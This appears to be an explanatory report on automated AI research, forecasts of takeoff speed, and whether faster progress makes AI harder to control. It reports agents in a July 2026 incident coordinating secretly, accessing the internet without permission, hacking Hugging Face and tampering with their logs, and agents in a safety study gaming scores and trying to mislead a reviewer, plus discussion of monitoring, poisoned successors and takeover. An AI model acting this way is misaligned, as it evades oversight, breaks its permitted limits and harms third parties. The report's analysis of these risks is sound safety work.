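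Even if the 26% figure is accurate, that share would not be enough by itself to double the pace of progress. If that part of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. A larger speed-up would also require AI to help with the other 74%, or people to do work they would otherwise have left undone. The index is better evidence of the direction of change than of its current effect on progress.

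In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to a later OpenAI update, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Performance was uneven across types of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

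These success rates are much lower than benchmark results suggest. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but Naam finds a similar gap in data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour neat problems with a clear right answer, while real research is messier. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

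Naam's data are better evidence about how well agents work independently than about the overall pace of research. An agent that fails half the time can still save hours if a researcher can quickly spot the failures and try again. Some failures are quick to spot, such as a training run that didn't start, but a researcher may need weeks to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers meant for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases is a very small sample, and Anthropic has since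 trained considerably stronger models. Still, the failures fit what Anthropic's staff told METR, since agents that can build and run experiments can save researchers a lot of time even if people still have to decide what to test and judge the results.

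## How fast could a takeoff be?

If AI systems could also choose what to test and judge the results, a company could run its research without people. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much progress would follow with a fixed supply of chips. Its scenario starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of progress would then fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. The first ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2.

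### Inside the simulation

The simulation runs the software loop forward one doubling at a time. A doubling of software is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months in this sense. Each doubling then sets the length of the next:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

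The returns to research, r, have the same meaning as before. The new number, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. It is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and have to share the compute for experiments. Software can't improve forever, so r also falls by an equal step with each doubling and reaches zero at an assumed limit. Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

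| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At the medians, the first doubling takes three months divided by eight, or about 11 days. Each of the next few takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then slows. The pace never rises much more than 30% above its starting level, so nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump.

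Other values of r give very different results. With the other medians unchanged, stepping through the rule gives about a year and a half of progress in the first year if r starts at 0.6, a little over four years at 1.2, and about ten years at 2.4.

The estimate of r began at 1.4, based on Epoch AI's data on computer vision. Forethought doubled this because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to allow for post-training. Forethought then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would already be gone. The factor of 2 used in the doubling was a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would make the final r about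 1.0, and progress in the median case would not accelerate.

The initial speed-up has somewhat more support. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average guess of 5. Forethought converts this average to 10 times for software alone, while a simple formula for research output gives 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy gains.

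### From software progress to total progress

The headline results count years of total AI progress, including progress from growth in compute. Forethought assumes that compute and software each produced half of recent progress. If compute stays fixed, software has to produce all the progress, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years of software progress. Making software progress eight times as fast therefore makes total progress four times as fast.

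The forecast depends on the assumption that software and compute contribute equally to progress. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year and training compute grows 3-fold, as some of the estimates above suggest, software accounts for about two-thirds of progress. Software would then need to improve only about 4.5 times as fast to fit three years of progress into one. Assuming that compute stays fixed makes the forecast more conservative, since a real company would probably keep buying chips.

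Forethought also ran two variants. One makes the company spend some of its software gains on shorter training runs. The other lets AI take over research gradually, over about five years, while compute keeps growing:

| Progress compressed | Main version | With retraining | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more into 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| 10 years or more into 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
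| 3 years or more into 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years or more into 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Retraining makes almost no difference in this simulation, unlike in Davidson's spreadsheets. The simulation already allows for training time in its estimate of the initial speed-up. It also assumes that companies shorten their training runs smoothly as research gets faster, and can lengthen them once progress slows.

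Forethought suspects that its figures for gradual automation are higher because it used different assumptions for that variant. The variant begins earlier, with more easy improvements left, so Forethought raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit further away. The higher figures are therefore not evidence that a gradual start leads to a bigger explosion.

Forethought doubts that 30 years of progress could fit into one year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress would require a 10³⁰-fold gain, unless some new kind of AI improved without large increases in effective compute. But the simulation could not have produced such a result, because the highest limit it uses is 16 years of progress, so the doubt is only as reliable as the estimate of that limit.

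### How much of this is guesswork?

The limit is the least certain of the inputs. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to take over research needs 10²⁸ FLOP of training, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. That leaves about four orders of magnitude to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do, with a range of two to six. For gains beyond that, Forethought lists ways AI could learn more efficiently than people and guesses a factor for each. For example, better-quality data might make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, and fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30 times. Multiplying the guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought cut the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

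One reader objected that nothing in the paper ruled out 300 or 3 million for the learning algorithm instead of 30. The reader worried that a long paper with equations and a simulation would make the forecast seem far better supported than it was. One of the paper's authors replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Writing out the mathematics lets other people change the assumptions and see what follows. But he agreed that the true uncertainty about the limit is much wider than the range in the simulation, and he removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper's forecast.

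The objection matters most for the ten-year figure. Since the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 16 years, 40% of the runs cannot reach ten years of progress, whatever the other inputs. Extending the range upwards would make extreme outcomes more likely. A limit below six years, or returns that collapsed long before the limit, would make them less likely. Forethought's 60% and 20% figures are useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, but I would not treat them as measured probabilities.

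### Asking forecasters

Surveying forecasters avoids having to choose a formula, though they may rely on formulas of their own. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Respondents were asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

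The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought it unlikely that growth in physical compute would speed up that much, and considered post-training the most likely source of a rapid acceleration. When they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Assuming AI success on day-long research tasks hardly changed their forecasts, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

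These figures are lower than Forethought's 60% mainly because the questions differ. Forethought assumes that AI has fully automated research and asks about the best single year. The survey question required a threefold pace over two full years, and a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. When the experts were told to suppose a panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

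The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chance of several extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. There were only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could change substantially with a few different participants.

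### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to expect a takeoff much sooner. The largest published revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

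They start from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolate in several ways:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
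| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If those sources are wrong, the dates that depend on them will be wrong too. The last method is especially sensitive because its February date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly because they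 considered the matter urgent, and they had not settled on why their model had been so far off.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years compared with the *AI 2027* model, partly because it assumed less speed-up from AI before that point. As recently as August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. It is reasonable to revise forecasts often as new evidence arrives, but these revisions suggest that the next report could move the dates by years again.

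Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year from the same METR report and her own estimate of a tenfold gain in research labour, which she calls very uncertain. She describes the extrapolation as "naive", and it holds only if the gain keeps growing as models improve.

Much depends on whether the speedup compounds. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, it would make two years' worth of ordinary progress by November 2027, but if its pace doubled every four months, it would make nearly seven years' worth. METR's central estimate compares the average rate after October 2025 with the rate before it, so it shows that the rate rose but not that it is still rising. METR did see some recent growth rates rise again, but the public evidence can't show whether this will last.

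Other people who take the report seriously expect something slower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He says Paul Christiano, who set out the case for a "slow takeoff" in 2018, now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon.

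Naam concludes the opposite, based on the slower progress of OpenAI's agents on real tasks. He argues that the gap between these forecasts and real work is widening every month. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, whereas the forecasters rely mainly on Anthropic. Part of the dispute may therefore reflect a real difference between the companies. Comparable figures from Anthropic on real tasks would help settle it.

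### When software gains run out

All these forecasts are mainly about software. A takeoff that stalled because software had reached its limit, or because researchers lacked compute for experiments, could start again once AI improved the supply of chips. Forethought describes two further loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so factories produce better chips, and AI running on those chips then designs even better ones. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, which increases the number of chips.

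Both loops add compute, which the software loop can't do. The new chips would also help software research, because a company with more of them could train larger models and test more ideas, including ideas that work only at large scale.

These loops are slower because they depend on physical work. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, but a better chip design has to reach the factory and then be produced in large enough numbers to matter. AI will probably also take longer to learn the work, because experienced engineers pass on much of the knowledge in chip research to apprentices without writing it down, and the experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also depends on advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

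Yet the slower loops may be more likely to accelerate once they are running. Past data suggest that each doubling of total effort in chip research brought about five doublings in computation per dollar, far more than the estimates of r for software. That includes growth in equipment as well as labour, so AI labour alone would achieve less. In production, twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many robots and factories, unless raw materials ran short. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate. Forethought's rough estimates are:

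| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90% if all three loops are running, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The estimated room for growth is as speculative as the simulation's software limit. Today's kind of chip accounts for only about two of the six orders of magnitude estimated for chip technology, and the rest would require designs close to a physical limit on energy efficiency.

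In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and hardware drives growth later. In another, software and chip design never accelerate by themselves, and the takeoff begins at about the pace of 2020–2024. Effective compute might still eventually double within months or less, because robots and factories would leave so much room to grow.

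The forecasts are easier to compare by what would show them to be wrong. No single outcome can refute a probability, so for some of them the last column gives the observation that would count most heavily against the forecast:

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, simulation | AI does all research and chips stay fixed | About 60% for 3 years of progress in one, about 20% for 10 | After full automation, software never improves 6 times as fast as before over a whole year |
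| METR, 2025 survey | None beyond the forecasters' own views | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) for a threefold pace over two years before 2029 | Effective compute grows at three times its old rate across 2027 and 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | METR's estimates hold and nobody deliberately slows down | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | At the end of 2027, leading companies would still rather lose their AI than their best human researchers |
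| Cotra | The acceleration compounds | Superintelligence within a year | Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old one in late 2027 |
| thezvi | No deliberate slowdown | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028 |
| Naam | Real work is a better guide than benchmarks | Fast progress without a sudden explosion | The length of real tasks that agents complete reliably starts growing as fast as the forecasts imply |
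| Forethought, all three loops | AI and robots do all the work of making chips | About 90% for eventual acceleration | With that work fully automated, each doubling of chip output takes longer than the last |

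## Does a faster pace make a takeoff harder to control?

A takeoff is controllable if people can notice a dangerous capability or behaviour in time and correct or stop the system. A faster pace makes this harder because it leaves less calendar time for safety research and institutions, widens the gap between the last model anyone examined and the current one, and adds to the work that AI does without anyone checking it.

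### Less time, wider gaps and unchecked work

Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at the current pace, and a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law to deal with it. The law is in force a year before the capability arrives. If AI progresses three times as fast, the capability arrives in one year and the law is a year late, even though the government still took two years.

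The outcome also depends on whether AI speeds up the response. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, compares computer security with biology. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up both, although organisations may still be slow to protect themselves. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

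The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps to put numbers on the gap that opens while evaluators examine a model and its developer keeps improving the next one:

**gap = points gained per year × years the evaluation takes**

| Pace of progress | Points per year | Gap after a three-month evaluation | Evaluation time that keeps the gap at 3.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent industry pace | 15 | 3.75 | 3 months |
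| Twice as fast | 30 | 7.5 | 6.5 weeks |
| Ten times as fast | 150 | 37.5 | 9 days |

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a gain of about 41 points that took the industry three and a half years. At ten times the recent pace, a model evaluated in a three-month study would be almost that far behind the current one by the time the study ended. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes a constant pace. If the pace started at 15 points a year and doubled over the three months, the gap would be 5.4 points instead of 3.75.

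A gap in points doesn't measure danger, because much of what evaluators learn about one model may still apply to a similar successor, and they can start work before training ends. The last column of the table also shows that the gap needn't grow if evaluation speeds up as much as development.

The amount of unchecked work could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens the chips can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced on average in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

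Frontier companies employ only thousands of researchers. If 5,000 people spent eight hours a day reviewing, and each needed 15 minutes to check one AI researcher's daily output, they could check the work of 160,000 AI researchers a day, or 0.8% of the total. They could check a sample, or have AI systems check one another, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. People who no longer do the research may also lose the expertise to spot mistakes in it.

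This backlog of unchecked work comes more from automation than from speed. A company with millions of AI researchers would have it even if progress were slow. But a company in a race has a strong incentive to build on unchecked work at once instead of setting it aside, as it could if it were in no hurry.

An incident in July 2026 shows how AI activity can go unnoticed. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried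 it out.

### The case that pace is decisive

If AI research accelerated sharply, institutions would have to respond faster than they usually have. Chan and colleagues work through a scenario in which the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, after which a year of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that waited for clear evidence of danger would start too late.

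Mistakes could also carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, could "poison" the training of its successors. At a faster pace, more generations could inherit the problem before researchers found it.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, reach a similar view for RAND, a US policy research organisation. They expect capability gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them. They also see a security problem already, because AI agents that do research inside a company have the access of a trusted employee to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the AI systems the company builds next.

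Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about how far automation has gone. No company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, which is reassuring about the present. But companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Control is still a concern because a government without this information can't tell how quickly it needs to act.

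Davidson, whose models of takeoff assume that AI can do all the research, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously" during the period when the most extreme risks emerge.

These arguments describe mechanisms, and nobody has measured how much the risk of losing control rises when the pace of progress doubles. Chan and colleagues give reasons why the effect might be smaller than they fear. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval before it could transform other technologies.

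### AI that does safety research

The most important reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this by asking agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests).

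For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring model checked the code for rule-breaking, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator.

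The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each failure, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each one:

**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

It combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root, so an agent couldn't score well while neglecting one benchmark. For example, shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

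The agents made progress on all ten failures, and in each case their top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced failures in almost every category of a separate audit, in which an AI held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But starting the agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents didn't need people to choose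 a direction for this kind of problem.

A smaller experiment is closer to what a takeoff would require, since it used one model to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the ECI, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

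### Would safety research keep up?

Safety research might accelerate as much as capabilities research when a benchmark can detect the failures it aims to prevent, but many of the most worrying failures have no such benchmark. A capabilities error tends to show up eventually because the new model does worse than expected, while a safety error may go unnoticed because a model that hides its intentions well can pass the same tests as one with nothing to hide. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this danger, in which Bowkis and colleagues argue that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's mistakes through when the work is hard to supervise.

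Faster thinking also can't speed up some safety experiments. An agent can fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked by itself for three days, the agent couldn't complete even one test in those 48 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can save the long ones for the most promising ideas.

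AI could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research. Suppose AI takes over 90% of capabilities work and 50% of safety work and does its share ten times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. Capabilities research would then run 5.3 times as fast as before, and safety research 1.8 times as fast. If AI became infinitely fast, these figures would rise to 10 and 2. The 90% and 50% shares are invented, and the real ones could be closer together, because capabilities research also includes judgements that are hard to check, such as which large project to back.

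A company could respond by assigning more of its AI researchers to safety. That would help it find and test more methods, but it wouldn't reduce the work of the people who judge whether the results can be trusted. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also had to be watched for cheating, which a monitor caught in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

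*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats the relative speed of safety and capabilities research as an open question that needs data from companies. Ord, in his Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, says capabilities may also speed up relative to deliberation inside the company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that development should move as fast as confidence in safety allows (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Under that principle, the pace would depend on the important safety question that takes longest to resolve, even if AI had quickly solved all the others.

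### The costs of going slowly

A slower pace has its own dangers, because it gives other developers time to catch up. The compute needed to match an existing model has recently fallen more than tenfold a year. If that continued while the leading developer stood still, a rival with a tenth of its training compute could match it after one year, and a rival with a hundredth after two. Rivals would probably slow down too, since they learn partly from the leader's publications and models. Even so, more companies and governments would reach the frontier. Any of them might be careless or malicious, and agreements among them would be harder to negotiate.

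Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the reasons to be cautious about slowing AI. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of runaway AI will lead governments to ban progress in areas such as biomedicine and ignore the costs to growth and national security. He still thinks people must keep practical control over how AI companies develop new systems, and he supports laws to enforce this.

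About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to at most 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of a world population of about 8 billion. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while counting the new developers at the frontier would weaken it. This rough calculation assumes that someone uses the extra year to make AI safer.

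### Gradual progress and advance preparation

A takeoff can be continuous and still be too fast to control. Suppose a company moves at ten times the recent industry pace and updates its models every week. Each update adds about 2.9 points on the ECI, less than the industry recently gained every three months, so no single update looks alarming. But after four months, the models have gained 50 points. Shivam describes a similar concern in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems*, that AI might gradually outpace the people who evaluate and supervise it without ever suddenly becoming uncontrollable.

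Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a clear warning either. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree about whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, new data may not settle the dispute, and it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, but he now thinks, according to thezvi, that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

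Preparation can make up for some of the time lost to a faster pace. Suppose a government needs a month to recognise a danger, six months to agree on a response and three months to carry it out. At today's pace of 15 points a year, models gain 12.5 points in those ten months. If officials had agreed on the response beforehand and could recognise the danger and act within two weeks, models would gain only 5.8 points even at ten times that pace. A prepared government in a fast takeoff could therefore fall less far behind than an unprepared one would today.

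This works only for dangers that someone has foreseen and can detect quickly. Preparation also has to start before AI is capable enough to do most of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion for later AI systems to solve. Poor preparation can lead to bad policy as well as accidents. The Institute for Progress warns that disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

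People can prepare for a takeoff without agreeing on how fast it will be. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and becoming more resilient, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. These measures would also be useful in a slow takeoff, but they would do less about a system that had already escaped its developer's control.

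### When one developer pulls ahead

A faster pace also widens the gap between developers. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At 15 points a year, that delay amounts to a gap of 5 points. If everyone moved ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the gap would be 50 points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. It could grow further if only the leader had AI good enough to accelerate its research.

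A leading developer may be able to stop and test its models without losing first place, but how long it can stop depends on how fast its rivals are moving. In this example, the leader is 50 points ahead. If it paused, a rival moving ten times as fast as today's industry would catch up in four months, while a rival at today's pace would need more than three years. Theft of the leader's model could end the lead at once, and competition or impatience might keep the leader from using the time it has.

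The same lead could give whoever holds it far too much power. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none becomes far better than the rest at planning and acting. A state might turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

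The kind of takeoff affects who gains this advantage. Forethought expects a takeoff driven by software alone to concentrate power among those who already own the chips and the best algorithms. A takeoff that also depended on making more chips would involve factories, suppliers and raw materials in many places, so more countries and companies would have some influence over it.

If other developers quickly gained similar capabilities, they could help keep the leader in check, but the leader would also have less time in which it could safely slow down. A leader has the most time for caution when it guards its methods closely and its rivals can't quickly match its capabilities, but that is also when outsiders are least able to see or stop what it does.

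## Can decisions about training slow a takeoff?

A large training run is one of the few points in AI development where a small number of people can slow progress. A run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so few companies can attempt one, and staff can stop it and later resume from the saved parameters. A company or government could cap the size of runs, pause them, or require evidence of safety before they continue. It could also restrict the experiments and automated research that produce better training methods.

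### Limits on the size of a run

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The Act gives the developer extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but doesn't forbid such training runs. A government could also use a threshold like this as a ceiling on training compute.

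Better algorithms erode either kind of limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of m each year, then after t years:

**compute needed = compute needed today / m^t**

For a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, this gives:

| Fall in required compute per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until a tenth of today's compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
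| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

The faster rates are estimates of catch-up progress, so they show how soon other developers could reproduce today's capability while staying below the threshold. Some would do it by distilling a model above the threshold. The slower frontier rate matters more for a developer who trains right at the threshold and wants to go beyond today's capability. At that rate, 3 to 10 times a year, a run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would have 9 to 100 times as much effective compute in two years as it has now.

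Algorithmic progress also makes a limit on training computation harder to enforce. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $30 million, and the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.3 a year. Two years later, training a model with the same capability would cost about $2 million if algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed 3-fold a year, and about $5,000 if it cuts it 60-fold a year. A government can supervise the few companies able to spend $30 million on a run, but it can't supervise everyone able to spend $5,000.

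The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate models that fall below it. But a regulator who kept lowering the threshold would also cover more developers with less efficient methods, whose models are much less capable. The Act counts all the compute used to train a model, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into ten small ones. It doesn't count the compute a finished model uses to answer, so a company can still gain capability by letting the model think longer.

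A ceiling on the size of training runs would slow ordinary progress substantially, but it would do much less to slow a takeoff driven by software. Suppose training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and algorithms have been improving 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If runs stop growing, only the algorithms improve, and the pace of progress falls to ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41% of what it was. If algorithms had been improving 10-fold a year instead, it would fall to 59%. But if AI made algorithms improve three times as fast, raising their yearly gain from 3-fold to 27-fold, models would improve about 1.2 times as fast as before the ceiling, even with runs no longer growing.

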